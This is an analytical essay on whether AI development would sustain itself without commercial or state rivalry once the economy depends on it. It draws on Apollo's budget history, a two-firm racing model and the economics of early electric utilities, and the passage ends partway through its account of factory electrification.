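# Whether AI development would sustain itself without competitive pressure once the economy depends on it

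## The claim and what it would take for it to be true

A few private companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They compete for customers, staff and investors, and their governments compete for economic and military advantage. Many people who want to slow AI development hope to reduce one or both kinds of competition. Whether that would work depends on what else keeps development going, and in particular on whether firms and households come to rely on AI so heavily that their payments would sustain development without competition.

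The Apollo programme had one customer, the US government. By the first Moon landing in 1969, around one-tenth of all American research spending went through NASA, according to The Irish Times' *Will the US respond to AI rivals in the same way* (2025), but the landings stopped in 1972 because the government wanted no more of them. By contrast, millions of households and firms pay for electricity and the internet every month, so no single customer could end either one by losing interest.

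Investors have put nearly $1.6 trillion into AI since 2013, according to a Reuters count cited in TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* (2026). That is five or six times the cost of the whole Apollo program, which was $250–300 billion in today's money. Most of the AI money is private, though the total reflects investors' hopes rather than what users pay.

The state's role in funding research has also shrunk relative to industry's. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) reports that Congress and the US defence department have raised their spending on technological research by 10 per cent since the early 1990s, while commercial industry has raised its own by 200 per cent. Most of the money for AI would remain if the American government lost interest in it, though some people still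 treat the Moon landings as a model. An article in Lawfare, for example, proposes a whole-of-society AI project reminiscent of Apollo.

### The argument

Set out in order, the case for thinking that AI would outlast the race has three premises and a conclusion.

1. An effort that depends on a sponsor ends when the sponsor's motive ends.
2. A technology in wide use has users who pay for it and who resist losing it, so it no longer needs a sponsor.
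3. AI is becoming a technology of that kind.
4. So, past some point, the end of rivalry would not end AI development.

People tend to state parts of this claim and imply the rest. Centre for Future Generations' *AI labour shocks* describes a loop that fits premises 2 and 3: better AI brings more adoption, adoption justifies more infrastructure, and the infrastructure cuts costs and speeds up development. Barnett (2026) comes nearer to the conclusion in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He argues that as the economy, the armed forces and daily life absorb AI, the visible losses from restraining further development grow, while investors commit large sums on the assumption that progress will continue. He considers this dependence difficult to reverse. But he still expects rivalry to matter, because a state that slows down alone would risk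 falling behind, and the plan he considers is an agreement among rivals.

The argument is weakest in the step from 3 to 4, because the premises are about whether a technology survives, while the conclusion is about whether anyone keeps improving it.

### Upkeep, diffusion and frontier development

Three activities can continue or stop. *Upkeep* is running, repairing and replacing what already exists. *Diffusion* is the spread of existing capabilities to more users and uses. *Frontier development* is research and training meant to produce AI systems more capable than any that exist.

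The regime Barnett analyses would allow upkeep and diffusion but stop frontier development. States would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computation. To enforce the limit, they would gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would let developers train dangerous models below the threshold. Companies could still serve existing models to any number of customers. Separating training from serving is technically plausible because training needs far more hardware. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors to train, but it then runs on a cluster of only a few. No government has tried this, and Barnett warns that the line between training and serving could blur, since developers can already get better results from a finished model by letting it run for longer. Even so, a hospital that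 already relied on an AI system could keep using it after such a ban.

That affects what "dependence" can prove. A technology is *load-bearing* if withdrawing it would stop or badly damage activities that people rely on and cannot quickly replace. Only existing systems can be load-bearing, since nobody can run a payroll on a model that hasn't been trained yet. The exception is financial. A lender whose loan makes sense only if next year's models are much better does depend on those models.

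Writers on this subject often move from "load-bearing" to "general-purpose technology" as if the terms meant the same. The standard definition comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, which the Journal of Econometrics published in 1995, and it has three criteria:

- many sectors use the technology;
- it has the potential to keep improving;
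- it prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it.

The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists steam engines, electricity, semiconductors and the internet among its historical examples of such technologies. Air traffic control software is essential but is not a general purpose technology, because it serves only one sector.

Continued improvement is part of the definition of a general-purpose technology, so it is circular to argue that AI will keep improving because it is one. The label fits AI's record so far, but it does not establish who would pay for further improvement without competitive pressure.

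### Two rivalries, and a strong and a weak claim

*Commercial rivalry* is the pressure on a company to improve because competitors may take its customers, staff or investors. *State rivalry* is the pressure on a government to fund or permit development because another state may get ahead. The Space Race involved almost no commercial rivalry. Governments ran it for prestige and military ends, as Neowin's *It's common to compare AI developments to the Space Race* points out, while private companies build today's AI for market share and profit.

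State rivalry over AI also lacks the reachable goal that let Apollo finish. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work), counts a contest as a race only if it has a defined goal state, so no country can win a "GDP race". ChinaTalk's *AI Race* compares contests without such a goal to the naval build-up between Britain and Germany before the First World War, in which each side cared about its relative position at every moment and neither could finish. If AI is a contest like this, no single achievement will end it, and state pressure could persist even if AI turned out to need a sponsor after all.

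Competition between governments and competition between companies reinforce each other. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how the idea of an AI race with China took hold in Washington while technology companies won large defence contracts, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents industry leaders and policymakers using the arms-race framing to resist regulation at home. A treaty that eased governments' fears of each other would therefore remove one of the companies' arguments against regulation, but it would not make the companies less afraid of each other.

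Firms that *use* AI would still compete with each other even if every AI developer merged into one company and every government lost interest in AI. Two rival insurers, for example, would each still want the better model. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) predicts that this competition will push firms to adopt AI and delegate authority to it, because those that hold back could become uncompetitive.

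The claim that AI development would continue without rivalry once the economy depends on AI has two versions. The *strong claim* is that frontier development would continue at about the same rate. The *weak claim* is that it would continue at some rate, perhaps a much lower one.

A model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, shows how the weak claim could hold while the strong one fails. Two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, standing for the state of safety research and of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* somewhere in between. A firm with capability *A*ᵢ whose rival has capability *A*ⱼ earns profit at the rate

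exp(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ), with α > β > 0.

A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance in step. If the leading firm's capability rises above the safety threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms race when that risk is low, but racing is no longer an equilibrium once the risk is high enough. In that case, two firms that are both at the threshold advance together at speed *g*.

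So the firms slow down but don't stop, and continuing is worth more to them than stopping. With a discount rate *r*, a firm that paces along the threshold forever is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) times its current yearly profit. If both firms froze where they stood, each would be worth 1/*r* times its current yearly profit. For illustration, if *r* = 0.10, α − β = 0.05 and *g* = 0.5, pacing is worth about 13.3 years of current profit and freezing is worth 10.

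How much this proves depends on two assumptions. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α exceeds β. If the two were equal, joint progress would add nothing to the profits of matched firms, and only the wish to get ahead or the fear of falling behind would explain their effort. They also assume that development has no direct cost, but training a frontier model is extremely expensive, and a high enough cost would cancel the gain from continuing. The firms also remain competitors throughout, and they have stopped racing because they fear the same disaster. The model shows that the weak claim is coherent and which quantities would have to be large for it to be true.

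*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) offers looser support for the claim. According to the paper, companies pursue artificial general intelligence because it seems feasible, advances science and promises profit, and because a less scrupulous competitor might get there first. Only the last motive requires a rival. But the paper's list doesn't show how much each motive matters, and fear of a competitor could easily be the one that determines how fast companies move.

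### The conclusions people could draw

Someone who accepts the argument could conclude that trying to slow AI development by easing rivalry would fail. Even if negotiators calmed the governments and the companies agreed to hold back, customers' spending would still drive development. Plans such as the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040, reported in Axios' *First look* (2026), would then target the wrong cause.

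Someone else could accept the same argument and conclude that slowing down is acceptable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a 2026 paper on the best timing for superintelligence, lists as one danger of a pause that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban. If AI development no longer depends on competition, that danger is smaller, because society would keep the systems it has and development would resume or continue more slowly, since people would still want what it produces.

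The pessimistic conclusion requires the strong version of the claim to hold for frontier development in particular, while the reassuring one requires only the weak version. A reader who cares mainly about keeping today's benefits needs even less, only that upkeep and diffusion pay for themselves. The reassuring conclusion could well be right and the pessimistic one wrong.

*We need a hardware moratorium now*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers another version of premise 3. It argues that stopping now would probably cause a recession, but a survivable one, and that every further year of debt-funded growth brings closer the point at which stopping becomes impossible. This is an argument about *lock-in*, where past choices have made it too costly to stop or switch. It requires dependence to make stopping more costly, but not to produce better models.

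### What would count for and against each step

Sponsored programmes that shrank after their sponsors' reasons faded and no other customer appeared support Premise 1. Cases where users took over the funding count against it, as happened with the internet, which began with government money. The premise should therefore say that the effort ends unless someone else has started to pay for it. A sponsor's motive can also fade before the rivalry behind it ends: the Moon landings stopped almost two decades before the Soviet Union collapsed. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of why organisations abandon AI systems, finds that a senior leader's backing matters a great deal and that changed priorities can end a project. These findings concern individual projects, so they provide little evidence about the industry as a whole.

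The test for premise 2 is whether users' payments, after the cost of serving those users, also cover research and training. Finance secured on what users will probably pay counts as self-sustaining too, but if that expectation fails, an investor can withdraw just as a sponsor can. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (December 2025) judged that proprietary generative AI was "not yet financially sustainable", since far fewer people reportedly paid for an advanced version than used the free ones. That judgement could soon be out of date. The market analyst Ed Zitron, whose views *American AI if the boom is a bubble* reports, argues more narrowly that OpenAI and Anthropic have revenue, but not enough to cover the training costs they project. He says he would be proved right if companies cancelled data centres on a large scale for lack of demand.

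Adoption figures alone cannot establish premise 3, because people use many things they could drop within a week. Better evidence would be the damage done when a system fails, the time users need to switch to another supplier or back to human staff, and whether they keep paying when prices rise. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, treats AI as infrastructure comparable to the electricity grid and names logistics, financial transactions and medical diagnosis among the activities it supports. His argument is conceptual, and he provides none of those three kinds of evidence. Reversals by companies count against his argument. For example, *To Build or Not to Build?* cites the payments company Klarna's retreat from an "AI-first" policy.

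The conclusion is the hardest part to test. A market with millions of paying customers attracts competitors, so there has been no period of heavy dependence on AI without a race. Indirect evidence for the conclusion would include customers paying a good deal more for the newest model than for last year's, or a company that kept training hard with no competitor near it. Spending that fell when a threat receded would be evidence against it. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* attributes hundreds of billions of dollars of planned investment to the belief that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence will gain a decisive advantage. If that is even half right, a change of belief in Washington would remove a lot of money. Bostrom thinks that competition among several actors would probably prevent indefinite delay, and he worries more about a single dominant actor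 or an international body with wide discretion over timing. His reasoning counts against the strong claim directly, and against the weak one wherever such a body could keep postponing development.

Some economists use "self-sustaining" in a different sense, to mean that AI systems speed up AI research enough for progress to feed on itself. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) holds that no earlier technology could accelerate its own development in this way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) tentatively estimates that the acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score of what models can do, raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. The available data suggest a smaller effect, but with wide uncertainty, and the paper's model does not rule out crossing the threshold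 in the near future. Such a loop would make each advance cheaper, which would support the weak claim, but somebody would still have to buy the chips and electricity it runs on.

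## Why lunar landings stopped after Apollo

NASA landed astronauts on the Moon six times between July 1969 and December 1972, and nobody has landed there since. The technology worked, and contractors had already built the rockets for two more missions, but no one would pay for another landing. Apollo therefore looks like a clear example of the first premise, that a sponsored effort ends when the sponsor's motive does. NASA's budget had already been falling for years when Neil Armstrong stepped onto the Moon, so the usual summary, that America won the race and then stopped, gets the order of events partly wrong.

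### One buyer and a deadline

In May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the decade ended. The goal was political, and the federal government was the program's only customer.

The best evidence of Kennedy's motive is a recording of his meeting with advisers on 21 November 1962 about whether Apollo needed another $400 million or so to stay on schedule. The *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House* shows that James Webb, who ran NASA, declined to call the landing the agency's top priority because he wanted American preeminence across space science and technology generally. Kennedy told him that the rest could wait. "I'm not that interested in space," he said, and the only justification he could see for spending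 on this scale was to overtake the Soviet Union after starting behind it. If the aim had been only to learn about space, he would have spread the six or seven billion dollars over five or ten years.

Kennedy was making the weak claim about spaceflight, that without the rivalry there would have been some development, but at a much lower rate. He also saw that nobody else would make up the difference in funding. When Webb warned that such a narrow priority would lose the support of able people in industry and the universities, Kennedy replied that "they're not going to pay the kind of money" the government was paying.

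Kennedy may have overstated his case because he was arguing with an agency head about money, but NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight* finds his remarks consistent with his conduct, since he had approved no significant extra money for Apollo before Gagarin flew. It adds that in late 1962 the Soviets had not yet committed to a lunar landing, and there was no solid evidence that they had a programme for one. So a rivalry that existed largely in American expectations was enough to finance Apollo.

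Kennedy also proposed making the race a joint project, first to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in June 1961, ten days after announcing the goal, and again at the United Nations in September 1963. NASA's analysis describes the first offer as part of a quiet search for a way out of his commitment. The space historian John Logsdon disagrees. In *Analyzing the new Kennedy tape* (The Space Review, 2011), on a recording made two days before the United Nations speech, he concludes that Kennedy wanted to protect Apollo from its critics. The House of Representatives was preparing to cut more than 10 per cent from his NASA budget request, and Kennedy expected further attacks unless the Russians did something dramatic. He told Webb that they needed to give the programme a military justification, but the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, would not supply one then or later.

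Logsdon's reading seems better, because he worked from the whole 46-minute recording, in which Kennedy says "we've got to hold this thing." On either reading, political support for Apollo was weakening by 1963, and the one other department with enough money to share the cost did not want to. On 12 November 1963, Kennedy ordered detailed proposals for a joint mission, but he was killed ten days later, and nobody can say how such a mission would have affected the pace. His death made Apollo a memorial to him and quietened its critics for a while.

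The public never strongly supported paying for Apollo. Launius (2003), in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, collected surveys from the 1960s onwards. In polls from that decade, a majority supported government funding for trips to the Moon only once, in October 1965, and a majority said Apollo was worth its cost only in July 1969, the month of the first landing, when 53 per cent did. Throughout the decade, between 45 and 60 per cent thought the government was spending too much on space. Launius warns that answers about funding shift with the wording of the question, but other polls with different wording point the same way. In a 1964 Gallup survey, 26 per cent wanted the country to "go all out to beat the Russians" to the Moon. Nine months after the first landing, according to The New Atlantis, a Harris survey found that 39 per cent thought it had been worth the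 money and 56 per cent did not.

Taxpayers paid for Apollo whether they wanted it or not, and when it ended they lost nothing they used in daily life. A household that stops paying for electricity, by contrast, loses something it uses every day.

### The budget fell before the first landing

The amounts below come from The Planetary Society's *Historical NASA Budget Dataset*, which draws on NASA's budget submissions and the White House budget office's tables. The official *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President* gives nearly identical dollar amounts for the 1960s. Fiscal years then ran from July to June, so the first landing, on 20 July 1969, fell at the start of fiscal 1970.

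| Fiscal year | NASA budget ($ billion) | In 2025 dollars ($ billion) | Share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 0.96 | 14.9 | 0.76% |
| 1962 | 1.83 | 27.1 | 1.18% |
| 1963 | 3.67 | 52.8 | 2.29% |
| 1964 | 5.10 | 70.1 | 3.52% |
| 1965 | 5.25 | 69.8 | 4.31% |
| 1966 | 5.18 | 64.9 | 4.41% |
| 1967 | 4.97 | 59.4 | 3.45% |
| 1968 | 4.59 | 52.0 | 2.65% |
| 1969 | 4.00 | 42.9 | 2.31% |
| 1970 | 3.75 | 37.6 | 1.92% |
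| 1971 | 3.31 | 31.3 | 1.61% |
| 1972 | 3.31 | 29.6 | 1.48% |
| 1973 | 3.41 | 28.8 | 1.35% |
| 1974 | 3.04 | 24.0 | 1.21% |
| 1975 | 3.23 | 23.0 | 0.98% |

NASA's budget, adjusted for inflation, peaked in 1964. It was 39 per cent below that peak in the fiscal year that ended three weeks before the first Moon landing, and two-thirds below it by 1975.

These totals cover the whole agency. Apollo itself cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*. Adding the robotic lunar probes and Gemini, the two-man programme that prepared for Apollo, brings the total to $28 billion, or $338 billion in 2025 dollars. This effort took three-fifths of NASA's spending in those years. Inflation-adjusted totals understate how large it was relative to the economy at the time. *Project Apollo 1960*, a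 data sheet by Dreier, the society's head of space policy, calculates that a project taking the same share of the economy in 2020 would have cost $655 billion.

Some of the early decline was normal for an engineering project. Spending on Apollo peaked in 1966 because designing and testing a spacecraft costs more than flying it, so a successful programme would have become cheaper even with a devoted sponsor. The lack of a new project to take up the money as Apollo needed less shows that the sponsor had lost interest, which the falling budget alone does not.

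In the mid-1960s NASA proposed using Apollo's rockets and spacecraft for long scientific missions, and estimated that a full programme would need about $450 million in fiscal 1967. It got $80 million. Between 1966 and 1968 President Lyndon Johnson, who was paying for the Vietnam War and new social programmes, refused to approve any of NASA's plans for the period after Apollo. *Lessons from the Past* (Logsdon, 2014) reports that NASA's share of discretionary spending outside defence, the part of the budget in which it competed with other civilian agencies, fell from 19 per cent in 1966 to just above 8 per cent when Richard Nixon took office in January 1969. Johnson therefore made the biggest cut, by putting off a decision on what would follow Apollo while the race to the Moon was still on.

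So the end of the race cannot explain most of the fall. A better explanation is that Johnson was willing to finish what Kennedy had promised but never agreed to pay for anything beyond it. Ordering the next generation of hardware years in advance would have shown a lasting commitment. But in 1968 NASA declined to order parts for any Saturn V after the fifteenth, and no other American rocket could send people to the Moon.

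### Nobody ordered the next mission

Winning the race to the Moon did affect what came next. Two weeks after the first landing, NASA presented a plan for a Mars expedition that would leave on 12 November 1981. Nixon had enjoyed the prestige of the landing, but Logsdon finds that he saw little advantage, at home or abroad, in further landings or in preparing for Mars. He told NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, that the polls and the people he talked to favoured cuts in space spending. In March 1970 he announced that space would have to compete with the government's other spending, and he gave it a low priority. His aide Clay Whitehead later observed that no one, including NASA, had ever given the White House a compelling reason to push space.

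The cancellations followed within months. The White House's budget decisions suspended production of the Saturn V. *Moonport*, a history of the launch facilities, records that Apollo's budget fell by nearly half in a year, to under $1 billion, and that the shortage of money had eliminated Apollo 20 by March 1970. Apollo 18 and 19 were cancelled in September, when further cuts took $50 million from the programme.

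The cost of an additional landing had little to do with that last decision. NASA had already spent the development money and had the Saturn V hardware for both missions, some of which ended up in museums, so the next two landings would have been cheap by Apollo's standards. AmericaSpace's *'A Nation of Quitters'* (2015) says NASA considered flying them in 1974, after a break for the Skylab space station. Scientists protested that the agency was giving up the most scientifically productive part of the programme, as *Where No Man Has Gone Before* recounts, and the chairman of the House space committee answered that his members had tried to add $220 million for lunar exploration.

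Nixon would have ended the lunar landings sooner. By December 1969, after two landings, he was telling associates that he saw no need for six more. Logsdon (2014), in *When Nixon Stopped Human Exploration*, adds that the near-fatal accident on Apollo 13 in April 1970 made Nixon afraid of losing a crew, and that he tried hard during 1971 to cancel Apollo 16 and 17 until his advisers talked him out of it. In its 1973 budget proposal, NASA said the programme had met its objectives and needed no funding for fiscal 1974.

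The Soviet Union was still a rival through all of this. What had gone was the particular contest that a Moon landing could win.

### What the contractors and NASA's centres could save

Many people needed Apollo to continue. At the peak in the mid-1960s, NASA employed about 34,000 people directly, and its contractors had some 375,000 more on its work. Companies pressed for as much of that work as they could get. In the 1962 meeting, Webb told Kennedy that McDonnell, which built the Gemini spacecraft, wanted to spend $25 million a month when NASA had allowed it $16 million. Boeing had offered to put 7,000 men on the first stage of the Saturn rocket, though NASA's schedule called for 3,900.

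More than half of the Apollo jobs had gone by the last landing. The contractors could lobby for Apollo but could not fund it, because their earnings from it came from the appropriation they were trying to defend. McDonnell also hoped to sell Gemini spacecraft to the Air Force, but that money would have come from the same government. A company facing a weak market can cut its price or look for buyers abroad, but no other buyer would have paid enough for the Saturn V to keep its production line open.

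Hundreds of thousands of people depended on Apollo for their income, but almost nobody depended on what it produced, which is the kind of dependence premise 2 describes. Suppliers who depend on a programme have a strong reason to ask for more funding but don't provide any, while users who depend on a product pay for it.

NASA's managers also had a reason to give up the landings. Logsdon explains that they cancelled two missions to free funds for future projects, and the project they most wanted was the Space Shuttle, a reusable vehicle for carrying people and cargo into orbit. In March 1970, in remarks quoted in *The End of the Apollo Era*, Paine said he had to take a $3.5 billion enterprise with a single purpose and turn it in a new direction. For an agency that needed a new direction, a decade of work developing the Shuttle was worth more than two additional Apollo flights.

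In October 1970 George Low, a senior NASA official, argued that the Shuttle would keep astronauts flying without committing the country to another great goal, and this argument won over the White House. The Shuttle also promised jobs, which mattered because the aerospace industry was shrinking and Nixon faced an election in 1972. He approved the Shuttle in January of that year. A few months earlier, the chairman of a White House panel of scientists had warned that most of its members doubted the programme could work without the kind of long-term national commitment that had sustained Apollo.

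The Shuttle was a success for the people who lobbied for it, and it sustained a sizeable human spaceflight programme. From 1974 to 1986 NASA's budget stayed between about $22 billion and $25 billion in 2025 dollars, roughly a third of its peak. Premise 1 therefore needs softening, because an organised group of suppliers may be able to hold spending at some lower level for decades after a sponsor loses its motive. However, the Shuttle's supporters could not keep human exploration advancing, and for the next half-century astronauts went only to low Earth orbit, a few hundred kilometres up.

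### What found paying users

NASA's defenders also argued that the money spent on space came back to the economy many times over. A 1971 study by the Midwest Research Institute put the discounted rate of return on civilian space research at 33 per cent. The physicist Ralph Lapp had already replied in 1968 that if the return was so good, NASA ought to be able to support itself as a private company. That doesn't follow, because research often benefits people who never pay for it. But it points to why such benefits, even if they were real, could not save Apollo, since NASA had no means of collecting them.

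Other organisations could benefit from technology that Apollo used if it had uses outside the programme. The best example is the integrated circuit, which puts many electronic components on a single chip. Texas Instruments and Fairchild Semiconductor had invented it in 1958 and 1959, before there was a lunar goal, but early chips cost around $50 each and few commercial customers could justify the price. The government could, and chips were bought in quantity by both the Massachusetts Institute of Technology laboratory that designed Apollo's guidance computer and the Air Force, for its Minuteman II nuclear missile. In 1962 nearly all American output went to government programmes. Manufacturers gained experience by producing at volume, and by 1968 the average price had fallen below $3 and other customers were buying more than half of the chips.

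How much Apollo contributed to creating the chip market is uncertain. Minuteman was also a large buyer, and computer makers would presumably have wanted cheaper chips anyway, so Apollo may only have brought the market forward by a few years. But the chip industry clearly did not need Apollo by the time the program ended. Its new customers paid for better chips as well as more of the same ones, and Moon landings never had such customers. This is evidence for premise 2, but not for the claim that improvement continues without rivalry, because chipmakers competed fiercely for those customers.

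Communications satellites followed a similar path. In the 1962 meeting, Kennedy had listed them among the desirable things that could wait. By then the telephone company AT&T had built a satellite, Telstar, and paid NASA to launch it. Congress authorised a private company, Comsat, to run a commercial satellite system, and Comsat's Early Bird satellite began carrying telephone calls and television across the Atlantic in 1965. Public money helped here too, since NASA had paid for the experimental satellites that showed Early Bird's high orbit would work. But a telephone company could charge for each call, and its customers still had a reason to make calls after public excitement about the space race faded.

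Weather satellites also outlived Apollo, but they remained publicly sponsored. The US weather service, which used their pictures every day, took over their operation from another public sponsor. People came to depend on the satellites, but they did not become self-sustaining in this report's sense.

In each of these cases, what lasted was smaller than the programme and useful to people with no interest in the Moon. AI could split in a similar way. Customers might keep paying for chips, data centres and existing models long after a sponsor stopped funding the largest training runs, and the industry would look healthy while frontier development shrank. The comparison is limited because frontier development produces what AI companies sell, while a Moon landing produced nothing to sell.

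### Artemis

The United States is now trying to return to the Moon through the Artemis programme. President Donald Trump made this official policy in December 2017, and as of October 2026, nearly nine years later, Artemis has not landed anyone. Apollo took a little over eight years from Kennedy's speech to the first landing.

Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, puts Apollo's cost up to its first landing at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars and projects about $105 billion for Artemis. He writes that the government funded Apollo "like a race it had to win". NASA's budget for fiscal 2026 is $24.4 billion, about a third of one per cent of federal spending, compared with more than 4 per cent in 1966.

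State rivalry partly explains why Artemis gets even this much funding. China intends to land its own astronauts by 2030, and supporters of Artemis in Washington regularly argue that America must get there first. In April 2026 the White House proposed cutting NASA's total budget by 23 per cent and its science budget by 47 per cent, while raising the part that includes Artemis by nearly 10 per cent. These priorities are close to Kennedy's, but a rivalry that leads to a proposed increase of nearly 10 per cent is far weaker than one that multiplied NASA's budget fivefold in four years. Jobs at NASA's centres and contractors have also helped to protect Artemis, much as they protected the Shuttle. Public demand explains little of the funding. In a survey discussed in The Space Review's *The value of public interest in spaceflight*, only 12 per cent of Americans called sending astronauts to the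 Moon a top priority.

Commercial money plays a bigger part than it did in the 1960s. NASA has hired SpaceX and Blue Origin to develop landers at fixed prices, and both companies are also spending their own money. SpaceX can do so partly because it earns money from launching satellites and selling Starlink internet access. Those customers would still need rockets if Congress cancelled Artemis, but they are not paying for crewed Moon landings, and NASA is still the only buyer of those.

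## How electricity paid for its own expansion, and where its progress slowed

Unlike Apollo, electricity had many kinds of customers almost from the start. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and by the early twentieth century American companies were selling it to shops, factories, streetcar lines and homes. Those customers' bills paid for most of the national grid. For about half a century the industry, made up mostly of local monopolies, also kept improving how it generated electricity. That improvement slowed in the 1960s, but Americans' electricity use kept growing until the mid-2000s.

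### How new customers made electricity cheaper

Samuel Insull, Thomas Edison's former secretary, took over the Chicago Edison Company in 1892. According to PBS, about 20 power stations then served only 5,000 customers in a city of a million people, and electricity was a luxury. It was expensive mainly because the equipment stood idle for most of the year. A company needed enough generators and wires for its busiest hour, and it had to pay interest on all of them all year.

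In an 1898 lecture to engineering students, published in Scientific American Supplement as *The Development Of The Central Station Part 2*, Insull said that the whole plant ran for only about 100 of the year's 8,760 hours and that interest was by far the greatest cost. The remedy was to raise the *load factor*, which is average use divided by peak use. The General Electric engineer Charles Steinmetz also said, in a lecture available on the website Steinmetz Decoded, that power gets cheaper as the load factor rises.

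Suppose that each kilowatt of capacity costs $87.60 a year in interest, depreciation and maintenance, and that the company has just enough capacity for its peak. The fixed cost of each kilowatt-hour it sells is then

$87.60 ÷ (8,760 × load factor).

At a load factor of 20 per cent, each kilowatt of capacity delivers 1,752 kilowatt-hours a year, and the fixed cost is 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 40 per cent, it delivers 3,504 kilowatt-hours, and the fixed cost halves to 2.5 cents. If fuel adds 1 cent in both cases, the full cost falls about 42 per cent, from 6 cents to 3.5 cents.

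Adding one suitable customer could produce that jump. A company that supplies only a theatre, which draws 100 kilowatts for just under five hours every evening, has a load factor of 20 per cent. If it adds an ice factory that draws 100 kilowatts for the same length of time after midnight, its sales double and its peak stays the same. The company can then cut its price, which brings in people who could not afford electricity before, some of whom will use it when the plant would otherwise be idle.

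*The Development Of The Central Station Part 3* gives the load factors of several kinds of customer:

| Customer | Load factor |
|---|---|
| Small fancy goods shop | 7% |
| Daytime saloon | 16% |
| Small lunch counter | 20% |
| Large dry goods store | 25% |
| Businesses using electricity for power | 35% |
| All-night restaurant | 48% |

Insull said that to cover its costs, a company would have to charge the customer with the worst load factor on his chart more than four times as much per unit as the customer with the best. He thought the fairest scheme was to meter each customer's highest demand and charge much less for electricity beyond a set number of hours at that level. According to the Encyclopedia of Chicago, his motto was "Low rates may mean good business."

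Insull also looked for customers who would use power during the idle hours. PBS's *Interview with Loyola University Professor Harold Platt for Program Two* describes how he offered cheap deals to all-night restaurants, persuaded ice companies to work at night, and gave away 10,000 electric irons to households that signed up. His biggest customers were the streetcar and elevated railway companies. Chicago politics had left the street railways unable to raise money, so Insull offered to supply their power and used the contracts to finance his first really large station, which opened at Fisk Street in 1903. Investors could fund the station without a sponsor because customers had already agreed to buy the power.

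Raising the load factor could cut costs only up to a point. Going from 40 to 80 per cent halves the fixed cost per unit of electricity, but going from 80 to 100 per cent cuts it by only another fifth, and no real system runs at its peak all the time. Further savings had to come from better machines.

Fisk Street also needed a new kind of engine. Larger piston steam engines pounded their foundations harder, so Insull asked General Electric for a steam turbine, which spins smoothly, larger than anyone had tried. General Electric refused to take the risk, so Insull took it himself. By then, according to the Encyclopedia of Chicago, he had a virtual monopoly of central station service in the city. His company paid for a major technical advance despite having few direct competitors, because cheaper power would win customers who still used gas lamps, steam engines or their own generators.

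Other utilities bought turbines and kept asking for larger, more efficient ones. The efficiency of electricity generation rose more than fourfold between 1905 and 1955, according to Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*.

### Why factories took decades to benefit

Factories adopted electricity slowly. The table shows electric motors' share of the power capacity that drove machines in American factories, calculated from Devine's figures.

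| Year | Electric share of factory power |
|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% |
| 1899 | 5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | 53% |
| 1929 | 78% |
| 1939 | 86% |

Damron, in *Gains from factory electrification*, puts electricity's share of factory power at 10 per cent in 1900, twice Devine's figure for 1899, but agrees that it reached about 80 per cent by 1930. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, reports that 3 per cent of American homes had electric lighting in 1899, and that homes and factories each took roughly two more decades to reach 50 per cent.

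The layout of factories explains much of the delay. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how one engine in a steam-powered factory turned long metal shafts under the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were working, and a single breakdown could stop the whole factory. The first electric motors replaced only the engine. In a textile mill, one large motor might turn the shafts for more than a thousand looms.

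During the 1890s, some manufacturers began to give each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. The last step, *unit drive*, gave every machine its own motor and became standard only in the 1920s. Manufacturers could then place machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead where the belts had been, and extend a building without rehanging its shafts.

These changes mattered far more than the savings in energy, since fuel or purchased electricity usually made up 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30 per cent, or more, with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Those were manufacturers' own estimates, but Damron's comparison of individual plants in North Carolina supports their direction, finding that plants that electrified raised their productivity and output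 relative to plants that did not.

The gains came only after factories had new buildings and machine tools. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute most of the slow adoption before the 1920s to old factories that still worked well enough that replacing them would have lost money. Toolmakers also had to redesign machines built for belts and pulleys. Utility prices, adjusted for inflation, fell substantially from about 1914–17 on, and investment in new plants surged in the 1920s.

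Manufacturing productivity then rose quickly. Output per unit of capital and labour had grown by less than 1 per cent a year for some three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 per cent a year, and growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups. David and Wright attribute this partly to electricity, but also to the end of mass immigration from Europe, which made labour scarcer and pushed manufacturers to use it better.

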